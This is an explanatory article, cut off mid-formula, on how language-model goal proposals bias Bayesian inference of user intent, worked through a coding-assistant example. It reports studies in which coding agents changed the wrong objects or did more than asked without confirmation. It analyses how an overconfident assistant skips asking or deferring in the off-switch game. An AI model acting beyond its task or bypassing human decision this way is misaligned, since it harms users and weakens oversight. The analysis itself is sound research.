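# Proposal bias when language models suggest goals for Bayesian scoring

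## How does a system infer a goal with a language model and a probabilistic model?

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they say or do. Robots that share control with a human operator depend on it, and so do software assistants that receive short, ambiguous requests. In many recent systems, a language model suggests candidate goals, and a probabilistic model then weighs them against what the person said or did. Splitting the task this way makes it manageable, but the answer then depends on the language model's suggestions. Proposal bias is the error in the inferred probabilities that comes from which goals the language model suggests and how often it suggests them.

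A coding assistant supplies an example. A user types "sort out the failing tests" and then opens a list of retired features. (Tests are small programs that check whether the main code behaves as intended, and a build passes when the tests succeed.) The user might want any of four things:

- A: repair the code.
- B: get a passing build today by any quick change.
- C: delete the tests of retired features.
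- D: find out why the tests began to fail.

An assistant that can run commands may do damage if it picks the wrong one. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in routine software operations, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 kinds of job, some explicit and some vague about the action, the target or the stakes, and gave them to five combinations of coding agent and model. In 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than the job required. The agents ran without asking for confirmation, and a user might have stopped some of these actions if asked. But asking may offer little protection in practice, since users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts.

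### Bayes' rule for goals

A goal hypothesis, written g, is a candidate statement of what the person wants. The evidence, written e, is the words or actions from which the system infers the goal. The prior P(g) is how probable the goal is before the system sees the evidence, and the likelihood L(e|g) is how probable the evidence would be if the person had goal g. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, which is the probability of each goal after the evidence:

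P(g|e) = P(g) L(e|g) / Σ P(h) L(e|h)

The sum runs over every goal h that the person might have. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

In the example, suppose half the users who make this request want the code repaired, and the other three goals are progressively rarer. The request fits all four goals, so most of the difference in likelihood comes from the file the user opened. Someone who wants to delete obsolete tests has an obvious reason to open a list of retired features. Someone looking for the cause of the failures has some reason to open it, and someone who wants the code repaired has very little.

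| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair the code | .50 | .10 | .050 | .227 |
| B: passing build today | .30 | .20 | .060 | .273 |
| C: delete tests of retired features | .15 | .60 | .090 | .409 |
| D: find out why tests fail | .05 | .40 | .020 | .091 |
| Total | 1.00 | | .220 | 1.000 |

The likelihoods don't add up to one, and they don't need to, because each assumes a user with a different goal. The evidence more than halves the probability of A and makes C the most probable goal. C is still less than 50% likely, so an assistant that deleted the tests based on this posterior would be wrong about 59 times in 100.

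### Inverse planning

The standard way to get likelihoods for actions is inverse planning, which infers a goal by working out which goals would make the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision works back from the image to the scene. Similarly, planning turns a goal into actions, and an observer can work back from the actions to the goal.

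Working backwards requires a forward model of how a person with a given goal behaves. People do not always take the best available step, so the model makes good steps probable rather than certain. Let K(s, a, g) be the expected total cost of reaching goal g from situation s when the first step is action a. The softmax model, also known as the Boltzmann model, then gives the probability of that action as

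P(a|s, g) = exp(−β K(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β K(s, b, g))

where the sum runs over every action b open to the person. The parameter β fixes how reliably the person chooses the cheaper route. At β = 0 all actions are equally probable, and as β grows the cheapest action takes nearly all the probability. Suppose a person in a corridor can step towards the exit, at a total cost of 5, or away from it, at a total cost of 7. If the exit is the goal, the step away has a probability of .27 when β is 0.5 and only .02 when β is 2. The same step is therefore mild evidence against the exit in one case and strong evidence in the other.

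Baker and colleagues tested this account on 16 people, who watched animated dots move through small mazes with three marked goals. The researchers paused each animation and asked how likely each goal was. While a dot's path was about equally direct for two goals, people divided their ratings between them. Once the dot had passed the obstacle and stepped towards one of the two, people clearly favoured that goal. The best inverse planning model matched these shifts closely. The test was easy in one respect, because the viewers and the model were both given the three possible goals from the start.

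The softmax model treats every poor step as noise, but people also take poor steps because they have not thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) replaces the softmax model with a planner that searches a limited distance, acts on a partial plan and then plans again. This method can infer which gem a player wants even when the player has wasted a key and can no longer reach that gem.

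A system that infers goals from speech as well as actions needs a likelihood for the words. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that assumes the speaker has a plan for both parties and mentions only a few of its important steps. A language model gives the probability that someone would express those steps in the speaker's sentence. CLIPS multiplies this by the probability of the speaker's actions, so it can infer which of several red keys the speaker means by "Can you pass me the red key?" It leaves the assistant's own actions out of the evidence, because an assistant that had stood still so far might otherwise infer that the person's goal required no help.

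### Why nobody can list the goals in advance

Bayes' rule requires a sum over every goal the person might have. The tests of CLIPS had four gems or 6 to 12 household tasks as possible goals, and the program went through them all. With G goals, T observed steps and a search budget of B per step, the computation is on the order of G × B × T, so it grows in proportion to the number of goals. But G can be very large. In the word-guessing experiment in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), the possible goals were the 150 to 800 English words that can be spelled with a set of 9 to 11 lettered blocks.

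Outside games, the number of possible goals may have no upper limit. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* that the same kitchen ingredients can become countless dishes. In an example from *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), someone who has just used a robot arm to pick up a sponge probably wants to clean a plate but could want to put the sponge in the microwave. Goals also change during a conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines "open-universe assistance games", in which the set of goals can grow or shrink.

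A designer can write a short list of plausible goals by hand, but the goals left out affect how the system interprets behaviour. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. A model that allows each person only one fixed destination can explain this only as erratic behaviour, with a low β, whereas a model that also allows for errands can infer that she has posted a letter and is hurrying to her next appointment.

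A language model can remove the need for a hand-written list of goals. Its training text covers a wide range of human situations, so it can suggest sensible goals for a scene that no designer foresaw. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, give this as the main reason for adding one to an inverse planning model. A language model can also base its suggestions on the evidence. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, showed how much this helps in a game where people see a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judge which other numbers belong to the same hidden concept. Ellis gave the numbers to a language model, which suggested concepts in English, and then weighted the suggestions using a prior and a likelihood. With a prior tuned on human judgments,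 50 to 100 suggestions were enough to match the average judgments of eight people closely, whereas an older model of the game had considered more than 5,000 hypotheses. When Ellis generated the concepts without reference to the numbers, the match was poor because few of them were relevant.

Weighing hypotheses with Bayes' rule can work better than asking the language model to weigh them directly. Gelpí and colleagues compared the two methods on a story about a person choosing a restaurant. The person walks far enough to see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. The sensible conclusion is that the person likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. When asked directly for the probabilities of 20 hypotheses, GPT-4o gave this one 1.2 per cent. When GPT-4o instead estimated how likely each action was under each hypothesis, and the researchers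 used Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities, this hypothesis got 48.4 per cent. Both methods used the same 20 hypotheses, so the difference comes from the weighing. The researchers ran each method ten times with a model from 2024, and newer models may do better unaided.

### One pass from prompt to action

The proposer, here a language model, suggests goal hypotheses, and the scorer assigns each one a prior and a likelihood. One language model can contribute to both roles under different instructions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that uses the whole procedure.

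A pass begins with a prompt, which in the coding example would contain the user's request, a note that the user opened the list of retired features, and an instruction to suggest what the user might want. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a different goal each time. Each answer is one draw from the proposal distribution Q(g|e), which is the probability that the proposer suggests goal g when prompted with the evidence e. Suppose that this probability is .70 for A, .20 for B, .09 for C and .01 for D. Such a proposer responds mostly to the request, which sounds like an ordinary repair job, and gives little weight to the list. Its most likely suggestion, A, ranks only third in the correct posterior.

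The scorer then rates each distinct goal, and systems do this in quite different ways. In REVOIR, the language model rates in words how consistent each goal is with the conversation. Its designers were wary of the probabilities a language model assigns to sentences, because these shift with irrelevant features such as typing errors and length. In *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026), the language model only attaches the labels "likely", "neutral" and "unlikely", and ordinary program code turns the labels into numbers and applies Bayes' rule. The robot of Fu and colleagues can compare the operator's joystick movements with those each suggested goal would require.

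Next the system normalises the scores by dividing each by their total. If the draws have produced all four goals and the scorer has the right priors and likelihoods, the result is the posterior in the table. Drawing A far more often than C does not change this result, provided that the system scores each goal only once.

CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the posterior. REVOIR can also ask a question first, and does so when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the penalty for asking. Suppose the right action for the coding assistant is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a single question settles what the user wants. Acting at once on goal C is worth .409 on average, while asking first is worth 1 minus the penalty for asking. The assistant should therefore ask unless that penalty is greater than .591. The calculation changes if the user can easily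 correct a mistake afterwards, which REVOIR takes into account, though deleted files are not always easy to recover.

In a test of household planning with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the users' preferences. A rival system trained specifically in when to ask reached 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. Other designs use simpler rules. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues asks when its uncertainty about the goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after the previous question. The robot arm of Fu and colleagues returns full control to the operator when the operator's movements fit none of the suggested goals.

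Two errors can occur even when the scoring is sound. The system can treat how readily the language model suggests a goal as a measure of how probable that goal is. It also gives no probability to a goal the model never suggests, however well that goal would have scored.

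## Why is the chance of proposing a goal not the chance that the person has it?

The prior P(g) is the share of users with goal g among those who make a given request, and this can differ from how often a language model suggests g when prompted. In the example, the model suggests repairing the code in 70 of 100 draws, but only half of the users who make this request want a repair. It suggests D, finding out why the tests began to fail, in only 1 draw out of 100, although 5 users in 100 want it.

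These frequencies distort the answer when the system keeps every draw and adds up the weights, instead of scoring each distinct goal once.

### Adding up repeated draws

Suppose the system draws N suggestions and gives each draw of goal g a weight w(g). Goal g turns up about N × Q(g|e) times, so its weights add up to about N × Q(g|e) × w(g). Dividing by the total for all goals gives its share:

Q(g|e) w(g) / Σ Q(h|e) w(h)

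The N cancels. More draws make the result steadier, but they bring it no closer to the posterior unless the weights are right.

In 100 typical draws from the example's proposer, A appears 70 times, B 20 times, C 9 times and D once. If every draw has the same weight, the shares reproduce Q, and A gets .70. A more careful system might weight each draw by its likelihood, but this still wrongly puts A ahead of C. The totals are then 70 × .10 = 7.0 for A, 20 × .20 = 4.0 for B, 9 × .60 = 5.4 for C and 1 × .40 = 0.4 for D. Dividing by their sum, 16.8, gives A .417, B .238, C .321 and D .024.

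The error arises because setting w(g) = L(e|g) makes the share of g proportional to Q(g|e) L(e|g). This is Bayes' rule with Q in place of the prior, so it amounts to assuming that 70 per cent of users want a repair.

A designer who notices the missing prior might weight each draw by P(g) L(e|g). The totals become 3.50 for A, 1.20 for B, 0.81 for C and 0.02 for D, and A's share rises to .633. The answer is worse even though the prior is correct, because each goal's share is now proportional to Q(g|e) P(g) L(e|g). A gets extra weight twice, once because it is common among users and again because the proposer suggests it often. These weights would be right only if the proposer suggested every goal equally often.

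Merging the repeats would solve this, but it is hard because a language model can word the same goal in many ways. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the example of a coin toss, where a model may divide its probability between "heads" and "the coin landed on heads". Suppose the coding assistant receives ten suggestions, all worded differently. Seven mean A, two mean B and one means C. If it removes only exact duplicates, it keeps all ten. Even with the right prior and likelihood for each, it then gives A a probability of .625.

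### Using the same evidence twice

Now suppose the proposer takes full account of the list of retired features and suggests each goal in proportion to its correct posterior probability. In 100 draws it would suggest A about 23 times, B 27, C 41 and D 9. Weighting these draws equally would give the right answer.

The proposer already suggests each goal with a frequency proportional to P(g) L(e|g), and so to its posterior probability. Weighting the proposals by likelihood counts the evidence twice, making each goal's share proportional to P(g) L(e|g)². That gives .0050 for A, .0120 for B, .0540 for C and .0080 for D. After normalising, C's share is .684, up from its posterior probability of .409.

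Before the evidence, the odds favor A over C by 10 to 3. A user who wants C is six times as likely to open the list as one who wants A, so the evidence shifts the odds to 9 to 5 in favor of C. Mistakenly using the same evidence again multiplies the odds by another six, to 54 to 5. The system is then as confident in C as it should be if the user had done two separate things, each favoring C as strongly as opening the list does.

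| Goal | Correct posterior | Draws weighted by likelihood | Draws weighted by prior × likelihood | Draws weighted by likelihood when the proposer already matches the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair the code | .227 | .417 | .633 | .063 |
| B: passing build today | .273 | .238 | .217 | .152 |
| C: delete tests of retired features | .409 | .321 | .146 | .684 |
| D: find out why tests fail | .091 | .024 | .004 | .101 |

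Excess confidence can also stop the assistant from asking a question it should ask. Suppose the penalty for asking is .4, so asking first is worth .6. The assistant would ask if it used the correct posterior, but under the inflated one, deleting the tests appears to be worth .684, so it deletes them without asking.

Under the same weighting rule, the proposer that barely responds to the list leaves A too high, while the one that responds perfectly pushes C too high. Replacing the language model with a better one may therefore turn one error into the other. Most real proposers probably fall between these two, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

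*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSMC, a system that uses evidence twice in this way. ModelSMC searches for simulation programs that fit measured data, such as recordings from nerve cells. It keeps a population of candidate programs. A language model revises some of them in each round, and the system weights every program by how probable the data are under that program. The language model also receives feedback on how well earlier versions performed, so the data influence both the proposals and the weights.

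Wahl and colleagues prove that the weighted population converges on the posterior for an idealised sampler whose proposals follow the prior, and they acknowledge that the working algorithm differs from this. They also tested the weighting on its own with 20 candidate models, replacing the language model with a random choice that gave every candidate the same chance. This test therefore could not show whether the language model, as proposer, uses evidence twice.

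Double use probably does little harm when the aim is to find one program that fits well. It matters more when researchers read the weights as degrees of support, as Wahl and colleagues do when they compare the weights of 1,445 programs to judge which electrical mechanisms in the nerve cell the data support. If the proposals already favour programs that fit, the weights will exaggerate how much better supported the top programs are.

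Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, handle the same difficulty explicitly. Their system works out which program a user has in mind by asking what the program should return for chosen inputs. Its prior is the language model's distribution over programs before the first question. When the system later draws new programs from a language model that has seen the answers, it divides each program's weight by the probability that this model would propose it.

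Squaring their likelihood also has no effect, because it is 1 if a program reproduces an example and 0 if it doesn't. The division is still necessary, because the answers also change how often the language model writes each program that fits. Evidence about goals is rarely all-or-nothing, since opening a file makes some goals more probable without ruling out the rest.

### When the proposer can serve as the prior

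Weighting draws by likelihood alone is correct if the draws come from the prior. Domke (2025) designed the method in *Large Language Bayes* so that they do. A user describes a statistical problem in plain words, and a language model writes many candidate models as short programs. Domke defines the prior probability of each program as the probability that the language model writes it given the description. The language model does not see the recorded data, so the proposal distribution and the prior are the same.

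The importance weight compensates for how readily the proposer suggests each candidate. It is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the proposal probability. Here the prior and the proposal probability cancel, leaving only the likelihood. For a statistical model, this is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all possible values of the model's unknown quantities.

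Because of the cancellation, Domke's method also doesn't need the probability that the language model proposes a given program. This is convenient because some commercial providers do not disclose the probabilities that their models assign to text. And when a model reasons in writing before it answers, many different passages of reasoning can lead to the same program, so the program's total probability is hard to compute.

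The same arrangement can work for goals if the designer divides the evidence into a part e₁ that goes into the prompt and a part e₂ that stays out of it. Bayes' rule then gives

P(g|e₁, e₂) ∝ P(g|e₁) × P(e₂|g, e₁)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The proposer stands in for the first factor, and the scorer supplies the second. In the coding example, the prompt could contain the user's request but not the fact that the user opened the list. Suppose the proposer then suggested A, B, C and D in 50, 30, 15 and 5 draws out of 100, matching what users who make this request want. Weighting by the likelihood of opening the list would give totals of 5, 6, 9 and 2, which normalise to exactly the correct posterior.

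So the shortcut works for goals on two conditions. The scorer must use only evidence that the proposer has not seen, and the proposer must suggest each goal as often as people have it. Keeping that evidence out of the proposer's prompt meets the first condition. The second is true by definition in Domke's method, but in goal inference it is an assumption about users that may be false.

### What weighting changed in Domke's tests

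Domke wrote new problems for the tests so that the language model could not recall published solutions. For most problems, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 1,024 programs. Domke discarded those that would not run, then compared the weighted answer with a flat average, which counts every working program equally.

In one problem, a user has recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days and wants to know the chance of rain on the next. It rained on 8 of the days, including the last three. Programs that treated the days as independent gave a chance near .36, the overall share of wet days, while programs in which each day depends on the one before gave a chance near .67. The unweighted average of both kinds was .573. The weighted answer was .793, because nearly all the weight went to a single program that allowed for dependence over several days. Weighting can move an answer a long way, but we can't tell from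 one short series whether it usually moves answers in the right direction.

Weighting brought no clear gain in two other problems. One was to track a politician's popularity from three pollsters' results. A single program again received almost all the weight, but its estimate was not obviously better than the flat average. The same was true of the other problem, predicting the next day's temperature in several cities.

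A harder problem was to estimate how the density of gold varies along a rod. So few of the programs ran that Domke generated 16,384 of them. Of these, 192 worked with a set of 30 measurements and 71 with a set of 150. With the larger set, one program received almost all the weight, and the weighted estimate was clearly better than the flat average.

A coin problem shows what it means to treat a language model as the prior. The user says the coin came straight from the US mint and landed heads in 14 of 20 flips. The two programs that best explained the flips each received a weight of about .036. Several hundred near-copies of another program received about .0032 each, but their combined weight was greater than that of the top two.

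This is the correct result if the language model is the prior, because a program with a high prior probability will appear many times in a sample. The result also fits the user's description, because the most frequent program assumed the coin was very nearly fair. When the user described the coin as bent, the language model wrote programs with much wider assumptions, and the final estimate changed accordingly. In both cases, the program frequencies reflected useful information in the description.

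### Is what a language model tends to write a good prior?

Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, argues that the sampling is correct even if those hundreds of near-copies reflect only the language model's writing habits, because the same habits define the posterior that the sampling is meant to estimate. People can still disagree about whether those habits make a desirable prior. Xu takes no side on this, and instead criticises the method because two programs expressing the same model can receive different weights.

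The disagreement matters more for goals than for statistical models because users' goals have real frequencies. If half of the users who make a request want a repair, a prior of .70 for repair is wrong, even if we call the language model that produced it "the prior." A prior over models of rainfall is partly a matter of choice, because nobody has a record of how often each possible model is true.

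The best evidence for using language models as priors comes from studies that asked them to state a prior directly. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) asked language models to estimate how strongly each feature of a patient predicts a medical outcome, and with how much uncertainty. They combined the answers to 100 wordings of each task into a prior for a simple predictive model. On five clinical datasets and one artificial one, at least one of the three language models gave a better prior than an uninformative one. The advantage was largest when training examples were few. In a study of urinary tract infections among people with dementia, the stated priors produced an accurate model more than six months earlier. That dataset was private, so the language models are unlikely to have memorised it.

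In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler and Hellton (2025) found that the language models they tested correctly suggested whether one quantity rises or falls with another. But the models' moderately informative priors were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data. Claude and Gemini did better than ChatGPT.

A model's ordinary output can have the wrong frequencies even when its stated prior is good. Capstick and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 to predict outcomes directly, before it had seen any examples, and working out which prior its predictions implied. The implied prior differed from the stated one on all five clinical datasets, by .15 to .39 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum difference). The implied priors were also less informative, because they often centred on no effect. GPT-3.5 is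 an old model, and the gap may be smaller in newer ones.

Wagner and Abend give two reasons to expect such gaps. First, people do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, for instance, presumably because few writers mention that a banana is yellow. Second, a model trained to give good answers should favor the most probable answer instead of spreading its answers in proportion to their probability. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most accurate prediction is heads on every toss. Likewise, a proposer that computed the correct posterior for the coding example and maximized its accuracy in naming the user's goal would answer C every time. Q would then be 1 for C, although the probability of C is only .409.

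Training makes this worse, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Early training rewards a model for giving each next word the right probability, not for giving each claim the right probability of being true. Later training concentrates the model's output on answers people prefer, without a matching gain in accuracy.

Experiments with much simpler tasks suggest that telling the proposer to offer goals in proportion to how common they are would not reliably correct the bias. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), researchers asked language models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. As the requested probability rose, every model jumped from almost always answering "0" to almost always answering "1". *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-70B was much better at recognising which biased coin had produced a series of flips than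 at producing such a series.

The problem persists in larger models. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) tested Gemini and Qwen3 models by asking them to pick at random from simple sets, such as the digits from 0 to 9 or a list of colours. Even Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.0 Pro picked unevenly. In all these tests, the prompt gave the correct probabilities. A model proposing goals would have to estimate the probabilities before sampling from them, and could go wrong at either step.

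The habits also differ between language models. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models strings of random letters and asked how many places in the alphabet each string had been shifted to encode it. Random letters contain no hidden message, so all 26 answers were equally plausible. Each model still clearly favoured some answers, and these differed between models. If a goal-inference system used such habits as its prior, replacing the language model would change the system's estimate of what users want, even though the users had not changed.

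Some of the departures may tend in a consistent direction. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 for the average amount of things such as daily hours of television, then for the ideal amount, and then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the spontaneous number was on the same side of the average as the ideal. However, many of the spontaneous numbers were close to 3 whatever the category, including 3.7 calories a day. Since the ideal was below the average in most categories, a general tendency towards small numbers could explain much of the pattern.

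Sivaprasad and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test with an invented hobby. They gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 imaginary people, with grades that marked either more or fewer hours as better. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but when it produced numbers spontaneously, they shifted towards the hours with better grades. If the same happens with goals, a proposer may suggest what people ought to want more often than what they do want. In the coding example, it would favour a proper repair over a quick change that gets the build to pass.

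Wagner and Abend recommend asking the language model to state probabilities instead of inferring them from how often it gives each answer. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so events given a 70 per cent chance do not happen 70 per cent of the time. Chan and Cotterell, who did not ask for stated probabilities, found that the language model's most probable program was right far less often than its prior probability implied. Wagner and Abend expect better training to improve stated probabilities. They do not expect the same for answer frequencies, because a model that always gives its best answer will produce the wrong frequencies however accurate its information is.

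For the coding assistant, following this advice would mean asking what the user might want, and then asking separately how common each of those goals is among users who make this request. The 70 draws of A would then only put A on the list of candidates. A's prior of .50 would have to come from the answer to the second question, or from records of what earlier users turned out to want.

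## What is lost when the right goal is never proposed?

A good prior helps only with goals that the proposer suggests. If the proposer never suggests C (deleting the tests of retired features), C gets a probability of zero, even though it is the most probable goal in the correct posterior. Importance weights can't fix this, because there is no sample of C to weight.

### How large the error is

The missing posterior mass, m, is the share of the true posterior that belongs to goals the proposer did not suggest. A system that normalises over the suggested goals divides by a total that is too small by a factor of 1 − m. Each suggested goal therefore gets a probability of

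P(g|e) / (1 − m)

Suppose the proposer suggests only A and B. The true probabilities of C and D are .409 and .091, so m is .5 and the other probabilities double. A rises from .227 to .455, and B from .273 to .545.

| Goals proposed | m | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | .227 | .273 | .409 | .091 |
| A, B and C | .091 | .250 | .300 | .450 | 0 |
| A, B and D | .409 | .385 | .462 | 0 | .154 |
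| A and B | .500 | .455 | .545 | 0 | 0 |

The odds among the suggested goals stay correct. B is 1.2 times as probable as A in every row, so checking the scorer's comparison of A with B would reveal no error.

A standard measure of the whole error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The missing goals should have a total probability of m but get zero, and the suggested goals gain that m between them, so the distance is (m + m)/2 = m. This is also the largest error the system makes in the probability of any group of goals, and it occurs for the group of missing goals.

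A list of goals can cover most users and still miss much of the posterior. A and B account for 80 per cent of the users who make this request, so a list of only those two misses .2 of the prior. It misses .5 of the posterior, because the file the user opened is evidence for C and D. The system can't calculate this missing share, m, from its own scores, because the scores of A and B add up to .110 and m also depends on the total for all goals, .220.

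### How many draws it takes

If the proposer suggests a goal with probability q on each independent draw, the chance that N draws all miss it is

(1 − q)^N

The example's proposer suggests C with probability .09 and D with probability .01, so each draw has a .10 chance of producing either. Ten draws miss both with probability .349, and twenty with probability .122. A proposer that matched the correct posterior would produce C or D half the time, and ten draws would miss both less than once in 1,000 runs. The same bias that distorts the weights of repeated draws can therefore keep a goal from being proposed at all.

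To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a goal at least once, a system needs roughly 3/q draws. That is 32 draws for C and 299 for D. Averaged over many runs, the missing posterior mass is

Σ P(g|e) (1 − Q(g|e))^N

which comes to .27 for 10 draws, .14 for 20 and .03 for 100. The later draws bring less because most of them repeat A or B. The formula assumes that the system sends the same prompt afresh each time. It doesn't apply to a single prompt that asks for ten different goals, because each suggestion then depends on the ones before it.

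### Why more evidence does not bring the goal back

Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it by a likelihood, so a probability of zero stays zero. Suppose the proposer has suggested only A and B, and the user opens three test files in a row that belong to a retired feature. Each time, the probability of opening such a file is .02 under A, .10 under B, .60 under C and .20 under D.

| Retired test files opened | B, according to the system | B, correct | C, correct | m |
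|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .545 | .273 | .409 | .500 |
| 1 | .857 | .092 | .831 | .892 |
| 2 | .968 | .018 | .958 | .982 |
| 3 | .993 | .003 | .989 | .997 |

Each file is strong evidence for C, but it is also five times as likely under B as under A, and the system can compare only those two. The system therefore ends up assigning B a probability near one, when the correct probability is near zero. In general, a system with an incomplete list moves towards whichever listed goal predicts the behaviour least badly.

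Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) point out in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that Bayesian estimates settle on the truth under suitable conditions, one of which is that the prior gives the true answer some probability. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) describe a related failure in which a self-modifying agent can no longer represent a concept and so treats corrections about it as noise.

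Only a new proposal can add the missing goal. In the word-guessing program of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the proposer suggests new words after every action, and the program scores each one against all the actions so far. If C joined the coding assistant's list this way after the third file, it would immediately receive more than 99 per cent of the probability. However, the word-guessing program also cuts its list to a fixed size at each step, so it can lose a goal it once had.

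### Acting on a goal that only looks probable

An assistant that acts as soon as one goal's probability passes one half would wait if all four goals were listed, because C, the most probable goal, reaches only .409. If only A and B were listed, it would act on B, whose true probability is .273, and would be wrong about 73% of the time. Normalising over an incomplete list lowers the real threshold from t to t(1 − m), here from one half to one quarter.

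The same problem affects an assistant that picks the action with the best expected value. Its estimate of an action's value is too high by

m × (average value under the listed goals − average value under the missing goals)

If the right action is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, acting on B appears to be worth .545. This overestimates its value by .5 × (.545 − 0), or .273, so the true value is .273.

Even a small m can be dangerous when the action would do serious harm under a missing goal. Suppose the quickest way to get a passing build also erases the saved test results. Doing this is a gain of 1 for a user who wants B, but a loss of 10 for a user who wants D and needs those results to trace the fault. The expected gain from B is .273 and the expected loss from D is .91, so the assistant should not do it. If D is not on the list, the calculation leaves out that loss.

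### Questions that appear to be worthless

Excess confidence can stop the assistant from asking a question, as it can when evidence is used twice. If the penalty for asking is .5, a question that settles the matter is worth .5 and acting on the correct posterior is worth .409, so asking is better. An assistant that lists only A and B values acting at .545, so it acts without asking.

If the assistant does ask, it may ask the wrong question. "Do you want a proper repair or a quick fix?" leads to the right action only half the time, because neither answer suits the half of users who want C or D. The question appears to settle the matter only because A and B are the only goals proposed.

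The most helpful question is whether the user wants to delete the tests of retired features. Under the correct posterior, the answer is yes with probability .409, in which case the assistant can act correctly. If the answer is no, B becomes the best guess, with a probability of .462. Asking first is therefore worth .409 + .591 × .462, or .682 on average, which is .273 more than the .409 for acting at once. But an assistant that lists only A and B assigns probability 1 to the answer no. It calculates that the question adds nothing, so any penalty for asking rules it out.

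This is consistent with a well-known theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which Neth (2025) sets out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. If an agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, then choosing after it receives free information never has a lower expected value than choosing now. But this expected value is calculated from the agent's own probabilities, and the information is worth exactly zero whenever no answer that the agent considers possible would change its choice.

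An open question such as "What would you like me to do?" lets the user name a goal that is not on the assistant's list. But an assistant that expects only the answers A and B will undervalue asking the question. The answer also helps only if the assistant adds the new goal to its list instead of treating the reply as weak evidence for A or B. The system of Ma and colleagues proposes goals again after each round of dialogue. It can also bring up less likely goals in conversation, but only if they are already on its list.

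### Does an incomplete list remove the reason to defer?

An agent whose hypotheses exclude a person's real goal may see nothing to learn from that person's objections. This is the argument against expecting uncertainty about what people want to make machines defer, which means letting the person decide whether an action goes ahead. Some researchers have hoped that such uncertainty would be enough, without any special rule, because an objection is evidence about what the person wants.

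Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, supply the mathematics. A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Switching off is worth 0. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot's gain from deferring over its best alternative is

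Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first term is the gain from deferring rather than switching off, and the second is the gain from deferring rather than acting at once. Δ is positive when the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, and zero otherwise.

Suppose the coding assistant is considering a patch that makes the failing tests pass. The patch is worth 1 to users who want A or B, and −1 to users who want C or D, because it would revive a retired feature or hide the cause of the failures. Under the correct posterior, both terms are .5, and the assistant gains .5 by deferring. With only A and B on the list, the patch appears certain to be good, so Δ is zero.

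If users never make mistakes, the assistant is indifferent between deferring and acting, but even a small chance of human error makes it prefer to act. If users decide wrongly 5 per cent of the time, the assistant calculates that deferring is worth .95 and acting is worth 1, so it acts. Under the correct posterior, deferring would still be worth .45 and acting would be worth 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive the incentive for a human who makes mistakes, when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

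Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

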